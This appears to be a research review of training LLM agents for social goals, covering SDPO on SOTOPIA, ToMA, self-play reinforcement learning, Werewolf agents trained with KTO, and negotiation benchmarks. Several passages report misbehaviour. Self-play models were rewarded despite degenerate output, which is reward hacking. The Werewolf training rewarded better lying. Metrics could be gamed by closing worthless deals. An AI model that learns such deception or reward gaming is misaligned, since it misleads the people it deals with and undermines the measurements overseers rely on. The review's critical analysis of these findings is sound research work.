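Most segments are short. In 909 of the 1,019 pairs in the final dataset, they have three turns, two by the trained model and one by its partner. Only 41 pairs have single-turn segments, for which SDPO is the same as DPO. GPT-4o usually places the error early in the conversation, at turn 3 in 580 of 1,202 sessions and at turn 1 in another 358. The final dataset leaves out 183 of these sessions, presumably because no replay improved them. When the error is at turn 1, the replay starts from scratch, so in about three cases out of ten SDPO gives the partner as much freedom as ETO does.

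Starting in the middle of a conversation leaves less room to do well than starting afresh. Ma and colleagues found that the best of five fresh sessions had an average goal score of 8.78, against 8.62 for the best of five continuations. But continuations make for a cleaner comparison. Amara has already rejected camping once by turn 3, in the same words both times, so a better ending is more likely to come from something Isabelle said afterwards.

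The sixth step is the crudest because the length of the losing segment depends on where the winning session turned out well, not on where the losing session went wrong. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the cut can include harmless turns or miss some errors. It happens to work in the camping example because Isabelle gives in at turn 5.

### The SDPO loss

For a pair of segments with $K$ of the model's own turns each, starting at its turn number $e$, the loss is

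$$L_{\text{SDPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+K-1} \left(d_t^w - d_t^l\right)\right)$$

- $e$ is the turn with the error. Turn 3 of the camping conversation is Isabelle's second, so $e$ = 2.
- $K$ is the number of the model's own turns in each segment, which is 2 here. (The sum in the paper has one term too many if its $k$ counts turns, which looks like a slip in notation.)
- $d_t^w$ and $d_t^l$ are the log-ratios of turn $t$ in the winning and in the losing segment, each calculated from its own history.

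Suppose that after some training the two winning turns have log-ratios of +2 and +1, and the two losing turns have −1 and −2. The log-ratios sum to 3 for the winning segment and −3 for the losing one, a gap of 6. Multiplying the gap by $\beta$ = 0.1 gives 0.6. Since $\sigma(0.6)$ is 0.646, the loss is −log 0.646 = 0.44. The loss still pushes both winning turns up and both losing turns down, each with a strength of 0.1 × (1 − 0.646) = 0.035.

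At the second turn, turn 5, the histories differ. The loss raises the probability of "I'll research park and campsite options" after Amara has said she is curious about camping, and lowers the probability of "Great compromise!" after she has proposed a hotel. These replies answer different remarks, so the pair doesn't include another reply Isabelle could have given to the hotel proposal. The pair compares two replies to the same history, as DPO does, only at turn 3.

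The SDPO loss equals the DPO loss when $K = 1$. It equals the ETO loss when applied to two whole sessions of equal length, as Ma and colleagues point out. SDPO's main novelty is therefore the choice of data.

### Is the derivation rigorous?

Ma and colleagues say that SDPO, unlike ETO and DMPO, is grounded in a rigorous theoretical framework. They borrow the occupancy measure from DMPO. They are correct in the first part of their argument, that the $\log Z$ term disappears from the difference in rewards if both segments have the same number of turns.

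The next part replaces the occupancy measures with the probabilities that the model assigns to its own turns, and here the printed loss doesn't follow. The chance of reaching a given moment is the product of the chances of everything that led to it. With the model's own turns numbered from 1, the occupancy measure is proportional to

$$\rho(h_t,y_t) \propto \gamma^{t-1}\, P(h_1) \left[\prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi(y_k|h_k)\, P(h_{k+1}|h_k,y_k)\right] \pi(y_t|h_t)$$

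where $P(h_1)$ is the chance of the opening scene and $P(h_{k+1}|h_k,y_k)$ is the chance that the partner answers in a way that leads to the next history. Both the DMPO paper and the SDPO paper leave out the last factor, $\pi(y_t|h_t)$, the probability of the reply itself. Dividing the model's occupancy measure by the reference model's cancels everything the model doesn't control, and the logarithm is

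$$\log\frac{\rho_\theta(h_t,y_t)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(h_t,y_t)} = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_t$$

So the term for any turn also contains the log-ratios of all earlier turns. The log-ratios from before the error are identical in the two sessions and cancel. In a two-turn segment, the first term is $d_e$ and the second is $d_e + d_{e+1}$, for a total of $2d_e + d_{e+1}$. In a segment of $K$ turns, the weights fall by one per turn, from $K$ for the first to 1 for the last. Keeping the formula as printed, without its last factor, lowers every weight by one.

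The table applies the three sets of weights to the log-ratios from the worked example.

| Source of the weights | Weights on turns 3 and 5 | Loss | Push on turn 3 | Push on turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO's published loss | 1 and 1 | 0.44 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Formula with the missing factor restored | 2 and 1 | 0.34 | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| Formula exactly as printed | 1 and 0 | 0.55 | 0.043 | 0 |

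For the segment length that makes up nearly 90% of the data, the printed formula, taken literally, leaves out turn 5 and reduces to single-turn DPO. The corrected version gives turn 3 twice the weight of turn 5. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, DMPO's weights for a two-turn segment approach the same two-to-one ratio.

Ma and colleagues attribute DMPO's unequal weights to a mistake. They argue that DMPO applies $\gamma$ twice, once in the occupancy measure and once when it adds up the rewards, and that each turn should count equally in the sum. But the $\gamma$ in the occupancy measure cancels in the ratio, so it isn't counted twice. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 doesn't make the weights equal either. Early turns still weigh more because their probabilities are part of the probability of every later moment.

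The formula for the best model has a deeper problem, which SDPO inherits from DMPO. It makes each moment more or less common according to its reward, even if no model could produce the result. Suppose the model speaks exactly twice in every conversation and only its second turn can earn a reward. The formula then gives more second turns than first turns, which is impossible. Shi, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general when the environment changes from turn to turn, and they offer DMPO as a good approximation. The SDPO paper uses the same formula without this caveat.

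Equal weights are better justified by the argument that Ma and colleagues criticise in ETO, applied here by treating the whole segment as one long reply to the history at the error. $Z$ depends only on that history, which both segments share, so it cancels as it does in DPO. The log-probability of the segment is the sum of the log-probabilities of the model's turns, and the SDPO loss follows directly. This argument also allows the two segments to differ in length.

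Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues reach the same equal weights by treating each word of an answer as a separate decision. In their derivation, the log-ratio of a step equals its reward plus the change in the reward still to be expected. When the steps are added up, these changes cancel, leaving only the expected reward at the start, which is the same for both answers, and at the end, which is zero. Here too, the answers can differ in length. But the proof requires that both sequences start from the same point, that both run to their end, and that each step fully determines the next situation. A model writing a single answer meets all three conditions, the third because adding a word to a text has only one possible result.

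SDPO's segments share a starting point but stop before the conversation ends. If the reward arrives only at the end of the conversation, the sum of the log-ratios over a segment measures how much those turns improved the model's prospects. The loss therefore still makes sense if the pair's label is taken to show which segment left Isabelle in a better position. The final scores that decide the label are a noisy measure of that.

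The condition on the partner is harder to meet, because the model playing Amara chooses her replies partly at random. Suppose Isabelle says exactly the same thing at turn 3 in both sessions, but Amara happens to agree in one and refuse in the other. The two log-ratios for turn 3 cancel, so all of the training falls on turn 5, where Isabelle is only reacting to Amara's answer. The loss then attributes the effect of Amara's random choice to Isabelle's reply. No choice of segment length removes this error, though comparing the average scores of several continuations would reduce it. Ma and colleagues keep the single best of five, which makes the preferred conversation more likely to be one where the partner happened to reply favorably.

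The equal-length rule does seem to help in practice. When Ma and colleagues made the losing segments longer than the winning ones, training collapsed. This may have nothing to do with $Z$. If the loss pushes down the probability of more text than it pushes up, it can fall simply because the model makes its usual way of talking less likely.

Which weights work best is still an empirical question. Shi, Yuan and colleagues found that a small $\gamma$, which concentrates the weight on early turns, worked best when the losing examples were noisy, and a larger one when they were clean. Ma and colleagues found that weights of 1 and 1 on three-turn segments scored higher than weights of 1 and 0, which is DPO. They didn't try 2 and 1, the weights their own framework implies. Their comparison with DMPO doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because they trained DMPO on whole sessions, so its data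 also differ from SDPO's.

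## Does the training make agents better at social goals?

The training makes agents better at social goals, as measured by SOTOPIA's scores. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with SDPO, their segment-level method, on 1,019 preference pairs and tested it on SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios, with five pairs of characters in each. When GPT-4o played the other speaker, the cloned model that SDPO started from averaged 7.53 out of 10 for achieving its goal, and the model trained with SDPO averaged 8.13. GPT-4o scored 7.90 when it played both sides.

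Each cell in the table gives the average goal score followed by the average relationship score.

| Model | With a copy of itself | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.90 / 2.67 | 7.90 / 2.67 | 7.47 / 2.40 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.18 / 2.96 | 7.92 / 2.79 | 7.53 / 2.54 |
| Llama before cloning | 7.24 / 1.94 | 7.70 / 2.49 | 7.19 / 2.13 |
| Cloned Llama | 7.81 / 3.05 | 7.53 / 2.78 | 7.18 / 2.59 |
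| Cloned, then DPO | 7.95 / 3.28 | 7.80 / 2.97 | 7.32 / 2.70 |
| Cloned, then ETO | 8.29 / 3.39 | 8.02 / 3.03 | 7.38 / 2.56 |
| Cloned, then DMPO | 8.28 / 3.37 | 8.00 / 2.98 | 7.41 / 2.54 |
| Cloned, then SDPO | 8.56 / 3.69 | 8.13 / 3.16 | 7.53 / 2.71 |

All four preference methods raised the cloned model's goal score with every partner. With GPT-4o as the partner, part of the gain only made up for a drop caused by cloning. Compared with Llama before cloning, the score with GPT-4o was 0.10 higher after DPO and 0.43 higher after SDPO.

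The gaps between the methods are smaller. With GPT-4o, SDPO is 0.11 ahead of ETO, and Ma and colleagues report only one test run because, they say, the results barely change when they repeat it. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, found an average standard deviation of 0.13 in the goal score over three runs of their own SOTOPIA tests, which used a different judge. If Ma and colleagues' scores vary about as much, a gap of 0.11 could easily be chance, unlike a gap of 0.60. The ranking is more believable than any single gap, because SDPO beats the other three methods with every partner. It also beats them when the starting model is Mistral-v0.3, another small open model. For that model, the goal score with GPT-4o was 7.60 after cloning, 7.83 with DPO, 7.94 with ETO, 7.97 with DMPO and 8.14 with SDPO.

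SOTOPIA also has a subset of 14 scenarios that were difficult for GPT-4. SDPO still raised the goal score there, from 5.71 to 6.69 in conversations with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o itself scored 6.10. But the methods that train on whole sessions lost most of their advantage over single-turn DPO. With GPT-4o, DPO scored 6.37, ETO 6.47 and DMPO 5.90. With GPT-4o-mini, DPO, ETO and SDPO scored within 0.02 of each other.

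### Talking to a copy of oneself

In self-chat, the trained model plays both speakers, so the score measures how well two copies of the same agent get along. Cloning raised Llama's goal score in self-chat from 7.24 to 7.81 but lowered it when the partner was GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues believe the cloned model is easier to persuade, which would explain both results. Two accommodating copies bargaining over the antique chair might settle on $80 within a few turns, and both would deserve high scores. The same buyer might pay $95 to a seller who holds firm.

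Self-chat scores can rise because most SOTOPIA scenarios leave room for both speakers to do well. Hwang and colleagues sorted the 90 scenarios by hand and found that both speakers can fully reach their goals in 36 and do reasonably well by compromising in 28. In another 13, one speaker tries to persuade the other, and only the remaining 13 contain a conflict that compromise can hardly resolve. A high self-chat score is therefore good evidence of cooperation but weak evidence that the agent gets its way with an unfamiliar partner.

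SDPO's gain over the cloned model also depends on how familiar the partner is. The gain is 0.75 when the agent talks to a copy of itself, 0.60 with GPT-4o and 0.35 with GPT-4o-mini. The training conversations included copies of the model and GPT-4o but not GPT-4o-mini, so 0.35 is probably the best estimate of the gain with a new partner. Even that may be too high, since GPT-4o-mini is closely related to GPT-4o.

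### What the ablations show

Ma and colleagues ran an ablation to see how much segment length matters. They varied the length of the two segments in each pair, counting the turns of both speakers.

| Losing segment | Winning segment | Goal in self-chat | Goal with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 1 turn (DPO) | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 turns | 3 turns | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 turns | 5 turns | 8.34 | 8.09 |
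| Same length as the winner | Chosen for each pair by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| 1 turn | 3 turns | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 turns | 5 turns | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 turns | 1 turn | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 5 turns | 3 turns | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Everything from the error on | Everything from the error on | 8.19 | 7.97 |

Most of the benefit comes from lengthening segments from one turn to three. Choosing the segment length for each pair adds another 0.16 in self-chat and 0.03 with GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues call this clearly better than a fixed length of three, but nearly 90% of the chosen segments have three turns, so the two datasets are almost the same and the difference may be partly noise.

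GPT-4o's choices look sensible but are hard to verify. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs and judged, on average, that GPT-4o had located the error correctly in about 27 and wrongly in 2. They rated the rest ambiguous, mostly because the choice was reasonable but they couldn't tell whether it was the best one.

Two training runs collapsed, leaving models that could no longer hold a conversation. In both runs, the losing segment was longer than the winning one. Making the winning segment longer did less harm, but the model trained on one losing turn and three winning turns scored slightly below the cloned model in self-chat.

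The model in the last row of the table uses SDPO's replays from the faulty turn but trains on everything that follows. It did no better than ETO, which starts every conversation from the beginning and scored 8.02 with GPT-4o. Replaying from the error therefore didn't help much by itself, and cutting off the end of the conversation seems to have mattered more.

The losing conversations matter too. When Ma and colleagues trained the cloned model to imitate only the winning sessions, its goal score rose from 7.53 to 7.65 with GPT-4o and fell from 7.81 to 7.76 in self-chat. SDPO, which compares the same winning sessions with losing ones, improved the model much more.

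Training on higher-scoring examples didn't produce a better agent either. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, write the winning continuations, which earned higher goal and relationship scores than the model's own best attempts. But the agent trained on them scored 8.11 in self-chat and 7.90 with GPT-4o, while an agent trained on its own attempts with the same practice partner scored 8.42 and 7.96. The model gave GPT-4-turbo's continuations a much lower probability than the losing ones, and Ma and colleagues think this gap explains the result. If so, one likely reason is that the two sides of each pair differ in style as well as strategy, so the model can lower its loss by copying GPT-4-turbo's phrasing, which doesn't help it reach its social goal. When both sides come from the same model, strategy accounts for more of the difference.

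Practising with two kinds of partner worked better than practising with one. The agent scored 7.88 against GPT-4o after practising only with GPT-4o, 7.96 after practising only with itself, and 8.13 after practising with both. Surprisingly, practising only with GPT-4o gave the lowest score, even though GPT-4o was also the test partner. The combined dataset was larger than either of the others, so its advantage could come from more varied partners, more data, or both.

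### Longer replies and the claim about deception

All the preference methods made the agents talk more, which Ma and colleagues consider reasonable because persuading someone takes more words than repeating a demand. To check that SDPO wasn't winning by length, they ended conversations after the SDPO agent's tenth turn, which brought its word count close to those of the other methods. SDPO still beat the other multi-turn methods, ETO and DMPO. But those two also lengthened replies, so the check can't rule out that the judge prefers longer replies and that this helped all three against the cloned model.

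Ma and colleagues also cite the rising relationship scores as evidence that their agents don't succeed through threats or deception, but an undetected lie wouldn't lower those scores. SOTOPIA's scores for following social rules and keeping secrets are more relevant, but Ma and colleagues report neither. The relationship score also didn't always rise. On the hard scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, SDPO raised the cloned model's goal score from 4.43 to 5.20, but its relationship score fell from 1.76 to 1.64. That drop may be noise, since there were only 14 scenarios.

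A more direct test would compare what the agent says with its instructions. If the buyer's instructions allow a price of $100 and the buyer says "I can't go above $80", the researcher can identify the false statement without asking a judge to rate the relationship.

### Training a model to guess what its partner thinks

Hwang and colleagues trained ToMAgent (ToMA), which is named after theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, rather than DPO or reinforcement learning. They selected the examples by simulating how each conversation would continue.

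In one of Hwang and colleagues' scenarios, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket. One wants to share it and the other wants to keep it. The researchers stop a practice conversation after at most four turns and ask the model to write two guesses about what the speakers are thinking, for example that the friend is cold and uncomfortable. The model then writes two replies for each guess. A simulated partner continues each of the four versions for up to four more turns, and Google's Gemini Flash scores how far each speaker has reached their goal. The guess and reply from each version become a training example if the two scores average at least 9, or if no version reaches 9 and it is the best of the four. After training, the model writes down a guess before every reply.

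Hwang and colleagues tested the models in self-chat, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Llama-3.1-8B's goal score was 6.11 before training, 6.67 when it was prompted to write down its guesses, and 7.48 after ToMA training. Its relationship score rose from 0.27 to 1.20 to 2.37. Training on the replies without the guesses gave a goal score of 6.88 and a relationship score of 1.28, so including the guesses in training seems to help. Qwen2.5-7B's goal score rose less, from 7.26 to 7.67.

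Imitating the winning versions helped Hwang and colleagues' models but did almost nothing for Ma and colleagues' model. Different starting points probably explain much of this, since Ma and colleagues' model had already learned from GPT-4-turbo's conversations and Hwang and colleagues' models had not. Hwang and colleagues also selected examples more strictly, normally using a version only if it went well for both speakers.

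The two methods can't be ranked by their scores, because the same starting model scored differently in each group's test. Before either group trained it, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.24 for its goal and 1.94 for relationships in Ma and colleagues' self-chat test, but 6.11 and 0.27 in Hwang and colleagues' test. The tests used the same scenarios but different judges, and the prompts may also have differed.

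ToMA's self-chat scores also overstate how well the agent does for itself. Hwang and colleagues tested agents on the hard scenarios against untrained partners of various sizes, and compared ToMA with the same model only prompted to write guesses. When a 3-billion-parameter agent faced a 32-billion-parameter partner, ToMA training raised the average of the two goal scores from 5.28 to 5.40. But the agent's own score fell from 3.63 to 3.48, so the partner's rose by about 0.4. This fits the selection rule, which rewards the average. Against the same partner, however, the 7-billion-parameter agent's own score rose from 3.77 to 4.14.

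ToMA also seems to use long conversations better than the untrained model does. When Hwang and colleagues raised the limit from 5 turns to 20, ToMA's goal score rose, while the untrained model's fell, probably because it kept repeating the same argument. ToMA's successful conversations contained more compromises and more proposed solutions. The smaller version sometimes failed by ignoring what its partner wanted.

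### Self-play with a reward at the end

Jiang and colleagues used online reinforcement learning to train a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which played every speaker. Each speaker's final reward was its combined SOTOPIA score from GPT-5. After each turn, a second network estimates how much reward the speaker can still expect. The algorithm uses these estimates and the final reward to calculate how much each turn helped, then divides each turn's credit among its words. Jiang and colleagues introduced this two-step calculation because spreading one reward directly over every word of a long conversation made training unstable.

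They tested the trained model in 100 conversations against the model it started from. They chose this test because, in their view, speakers with opposing goals can't both raise their scores. That is true of only a minority of SOTOPIA scenarios, but a fixed opponent is still a good idea because it avoids having two copies of the same model agree with each other. The trained model made moderate but consistent gains on the SOTOPIA dimensions they report. It also did better against this opponent than Yu and colleagues' SOTOPIA-RL model, which learned from a reward for each reply.

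The gains were larger on five new measures, including empathy, persuasion skill and especially willingness to compromise. Jiang and colleagues present these as social skills that emerged without being rewarded. But GPT-5 judged both the new measures and the training conversations, so any habit it tends to score highly would raise both sets of scores. In one of their examples, Alex wants fried chicken and Sam wants to eat healthily, and the model, playing Alex, proposes "fried chicken tonight" with a promise of a salad bar tomorrow. This may be a good compromise between real friends, but the simulation ends before the next day, so Alex gives up nothing by promising and no later turn can show whether he keeps the promise.

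During training, the models also sometimes repeated their instructions or mixed languages mid-conversation, and still earned a reward if the conversation ended well. Jiang and colleagues countered this by first training on good examples, having GPT-5 check each turn and removing the reward from poor ones, and stopping when the problem became severe. They say that training fails easily without these measures and that the problem is still a central challenge.

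### Werewolf, and games against people

In Werewolf, a party game also known as Mafia, each player is secretly a werewolf or a villager. The werewolves know each other and kill a villager each night. During the day everyone talks and then votes to eliminate a suspect. Some villagers have special powers: the Seer can check one player's identity each night, and the Witch has one potion that saves a player and one that kills. The game suits this research because its rules determine the winner, so researchers don't need a model to judge the outcome.

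Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Werewolf with the same self-play method, rewarding each player on the winning side. Using the trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. They report that surviving werewolves concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for eliminated ones. Because this compares survivors with eliminated players, it doesn't show how much training increased concealment.

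Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, went further and tested their model against people. They first had 17 experienced players annotate 331 games with the reasoning behind their moves, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters to imitate the players. These models then played nine-player games with a mix of models, including GPT-4o and other fine-tuned models. Ye and colleagues collected 12,000 moves labelled good and 8,000 labelled bad from these games, and used them for further training with KTO.

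The labels came from three sources. Simple rules covered votes and night-time actions, for example counting it as good when a Seer finds a werewolf and bad when a Witch poisons a villager. A speech counted as bad if the other players then voted the speaker out. GPT-4o also checked speeches against the known facts of the game.

Against other models, the 72-billion-parameter version won 61% of its games on average, compared with 54.6% for the cloned model and 49.6% for GPT-4o. When Ye and colleagues replaced one of the special roles with a new one, this version won 56.3%, almost the same as GPT-4o (56.0%) but still more than the cloned model (50.7%).

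The human tests used 14 players who had each played more than a thousand games. In 20 games, the model played one whole team and people played the other. The model won 12, five of ten as villagers and seven of ten as werewolves. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model is on a par with expert players. The result is compatible with that. A model exactly as good as its opponents would win at least 12 of 20 games about a quarter of the time. In 30 further games that mixed people and models on both teams, the model won 61.8% (± 8.3 points), while the human players averaged 54%.

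Players also had to guess whether each of the others was a person or a machine. They were right about this model 48.9% of the time and about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. Most of the resemblance to people came from imitation, because players were already right about the cloned model only 53.0% of the time.

In one game, the human werewolves attacked one of their own on the first night, and the model's Witch used her potion to save him. He then claimed to be the Seer, and the model's villagers voted out the real Seer, though they recovered and won the game. The human players had found a weakness that came directly from the rules for labelling moves, which count saving someone on the first night as good and saving nobody as bad. After training, the Witch saved someone on the first night in 100% of the model's games against GPT-4o, up from 58%.

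Ye and colleagues' ablations on the 14-billion-parameter model support two of the lessons from SDPO. The first concerns practice partners. The version that practised with varied partners won 53.4% of its games on average, compared with 48.3% for the version that practised only with the cloned model (self-play). Both learned from 20,000 labelled moves, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The self-play version won more often than the other when playing the cloned model (62% compared with 52%), but much less often when playing GPT-4o (44% compared with 63%).

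Credit assignment also matters. When Ye and colleagues labelled every move of a winning player good and every move of a losing player bad, the resulting model won 45.8% of its games. In the same comparison, a model trained with labels for individual moves won 54.5%, and the cloned model, which had no preference training, won 49.6%. Imitating only the expert players' good moves didn't help either, just as imitating winning sessions hadn't helped Llama.

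Some of the improvement is better lying. The training counted a werewolf's speech as good if the player survived the vote, and the check against known facts doesn't catch a false claim about a role only the speaker knows. When the trained model played the werewolves, GPT-4o's Witch poisoned innocent villagers in 48% of games, up from 32% when the cloned model played them. Ye and colleagues compare this deception to bluffing in poker and say the skill should stay inside the game, but they report no test of whether it does.

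## Does it make better negotiators?

Bargaining is a stricter test than SOTOPIA's open conversations because researchers set the prices and preferences, so they can calculate each side's result without a model judge. Training can help an agent get a larger share or close more deals. But little of the evidence comes from training on preference pairs, and nearly all of it comes from negotiations between two models.

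### What untrained models get wrong

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, negotiated the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and each side had private weights for how much each term mattered. In some runs, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A score of 0 means a side did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got everything it wanted.

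| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The list didn't reliably help the side that received it. The informed buyer's gain of 0.016 is about the size of the statistical error, and the informed seller did slightly worse than the uninformed one while its buyer did better. Sellers tended to offer what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different versions of the car, such as different interiors, the buyer usually got its choice, and the sellers who gave way didn't get a noticeably higher price. The models' written reasoning accurately described the other side's priorities from early in the talks, so they had taken in the list from their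 prompt.

The first price either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much the two sides cared about price did. Oh and colleagues found a similar effect in camera sales. When the seller opened at $520 instead of $550, the average price Gemini 1.5 Pro paid fell from about $445 to $432. When the buyer named a price first, the average fell to $423, although a smaller Gemini model gained nothing from going first.

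Cosentino and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a template that made the agent write down what it would give up and what it wanted in return before each offer. The deals became no more efficient. Among informed pairs, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, though this may be chance, since the share was 13% in one run of the uninformed condition and 5% in another. The agents could state a sensible trade, but they didn't pursue it over several turns. Cosentino and colleagues suggest training on whole negotiations instead of on the quality of single turns.

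Models do worse when they have to work out the other side's priorities from the conversation alone. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations about job offers and supply contracts. Each covered five issues, with five options per issue, so they could compare every deal with all 3,125 possible ones. On one issue, both sides always wanted the same option. The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of the talks, but their deals lost on average 20.5% of the joint value available, and 76.6% of the deals missed the option both sides wanted.

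A package drawn at random from those both sides would accept loses 24.1% of the joint value and misses the shared option about 75% of the time. The conversation therefore saved only about four points of joint value over a random choice, and it didn't help on the issue where the agents just had to notice that they agreed.

Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to agents assuming that their partner shared their preferences. They gave a model its own preferences and asked it to identify one speaker's top priority from a transcript. On the same transcripts, the model was right 66.6% of the time when its preferences matched the speaker's and 51.6% when they were reversed.

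A third study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and compared the models with a rational benchmark. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller have to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knows the likely demand for the product. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given what it believes and revises its beliefs sensibly after every offer.

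The models captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, far more than in Li and colleagues' talks. One likely reason is that Liang and Xu's prompts gave the agents the payoff formulas and the possible levels of demand, so they had much less to work out. The agents needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the benchmark. If a deal loses value with delay, the extra rounds destroy 21 to 34% of the surplus, depending on how patient the two sides are. Liang and Xu treat this calculation as a stress test, because two programs can exchange offers in seconds.

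The weakest group of models also accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. But how the two sides split the surplus depended mostly on the patience assigned to each agent in its prompt. An agent can therefore win a larger share without any training if someone changes a number in its instructions.

### MERIT and the gains from prompting

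Better prompts alone can improve bargaining. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023), two models haggled over a price, then played again after a third criticised one of them and suggested tactics such as flinching at an offer or staying silent. *AgreeMate* (2024) added fine-tuning, training separate models as buyers and sellers.

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, used a score as feedback for the buyer. It is the one that they fitted to people's choices and later renamed MERIT:

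$$\text{MERIT} = 1.014\,\frac{L-p}{L-c} + 0.881\,\frac{a-p}{a-c} + 1.105\,q$$

- $p$ is the price paid, $L$ is the most the buyer would pay, $c$ is the seller's cost and $a$ is the seller's first asking price.
- The first fraction is the buyer's share of the surplus.
- The second fraction measures how far the price came down from the asking price.
- $q$ measures how closely the item bought matches the item wanted. It is 1 if they are the same.

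The score rewards closing a deal even when the buyer gains nothing from it. Suppose a camera cost the seller $400, the asking price is $550 and the buyer can pay up to $500. A deal at $450 scores 2.20 out of a possible 3. A deal at $500 leaves the buyer no better off than no deal, but it scores 1.40 because the buyer got the right camera and talked the price down a little, while no deal scores 0.

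This makes the gains harder to interpret. In the 2025 experiments, prompting with the score raised GPT-4o's deal rate by 19.3 points and its score by 0.50. GPT-4o-mini's deal rate rose by 14.4 points, but its score rose by only 0.05. Every closed deal scores well above zero, so GPT-4o-mini's deals must have become worse on average.

The 2026 paper tests buyers in AgoraBench, a set of nine market settings that include monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. Its prompt gives the buyer the MERIT formula as a private reward and tells it to estimate the seller's cost. Oh and colleagues compared this prompt with ReAct, a standard prompt that makes a model write down its reasoning before it acts. With six recent models as buyers and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller, the average score for a single product rose from 1.58 with ReAct to 1.75 with the new prompt. Some of that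 gain may have come only from the models following the formula in their prompt, since the paper used the same formula to score them.

The choice of measure matters a lot when comparing the MERIT prompt with a simple rule that opens at half the buyer's budget and raises the offer in equal steps. With the same buyers and seller, the rule closed only 36.2% of the single-product negotiations, compared with 96.6% for the MERIT prompt, and its average score was 0.997. But the rule took nearly everything in the deals it closed. Dividing its average score by its deal rate gives about 2.75 per closed deal, compared with 1.81 for the MERIT prompt.

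### Fine-tuning on dialogues that people preferred

People's choices between pairs of dialogues are the kind of data DPO needs, but Oh and colleagues fine-tuned by imitation instead. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI, to reproduce the buyer's turns in the dialogues people preferred, and did not train on the rejected dialogues.

| Buyer (gpt-oss-20b) | One product: score | One product: deals | Several products: score | Several products: deals | Several products: score per closed deal |
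|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct prompt | 1.325 | 89.3% | 0.986 | 65.3% | 1.51 |
| MERIT prompt | 1.413 | 91.3% | 1.410 | 86.6% | 1.63 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.332 | 89.6% | 1.459 | 93.1% | 1.57 |

The last column divides the score by the deal rate. With one product, fine-tuning barely improved on ReAct and did worse than the MERIT prompt. With several products, fine-tuning had the highest score, but nearly nine-tenths of its gain over ReAct came from closing more deals. The MERIT prompt got slightly better terms in the deals it closed.

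The result still has some value because the test differed from the training. Oh and colleagues trained the buyer only on dialogues from one market setting, with GPT and Gemini models on both sides, and tested it in all nine settings against a DeepSeek seller. They don't report how much the scores in this comparison vary between training runs, so the 0.05 gap between fine-tuning and the MERIT prompt may be noise.

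### DPO on negotiation transcripts

Few published studies seem to train negotiators on preference pairs. SOTOPIA includes some haggling, so Ma and colleagues' SDPO agents practiced it, but a model judge scored the results. The closest KTO study is the Werewolf experiment, which involves persuasion and bluffing but no bargaining over price.

Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, do apply DPO to negotiation. They had ChatGPT write 840 dialogues between a job candidate and an employer and 1,648 about dividing up camping supplies. Before each of the agent's replies, the dialogue contains a rationale, which names the other speaker's emotion, its cause, a strategy for dealing with it and the reason for choosing that strategy. Kajare and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to imitate these dialogues and then repeated two steps:

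1. The model writes several rationales for the same point in a conversation. If the reply that follows from a rationale closely resembles ChatGPT's original reply, the rationale counts as preferred. If it differs too much, the rationale counts as rejected. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.
2. The DPO-trained model writes new rationales. Kajare and colleagues keep those whose replies resemble ChatGPT's, add them to the data and train a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B by imitation.

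This is single-turn DPO, and the final agent learns from it only indirectly, by imitating text that a DPO-trained model wrote. Neither step uses an opponent, a price or a deal. If the employer played by ChatGPT calms a frustrated candidate by talking about promotion, a reply that trades a lower salary for extra leave may be marked as rejected because it is less similar to ChatGPT's reply, even if both people would have been happier with it.

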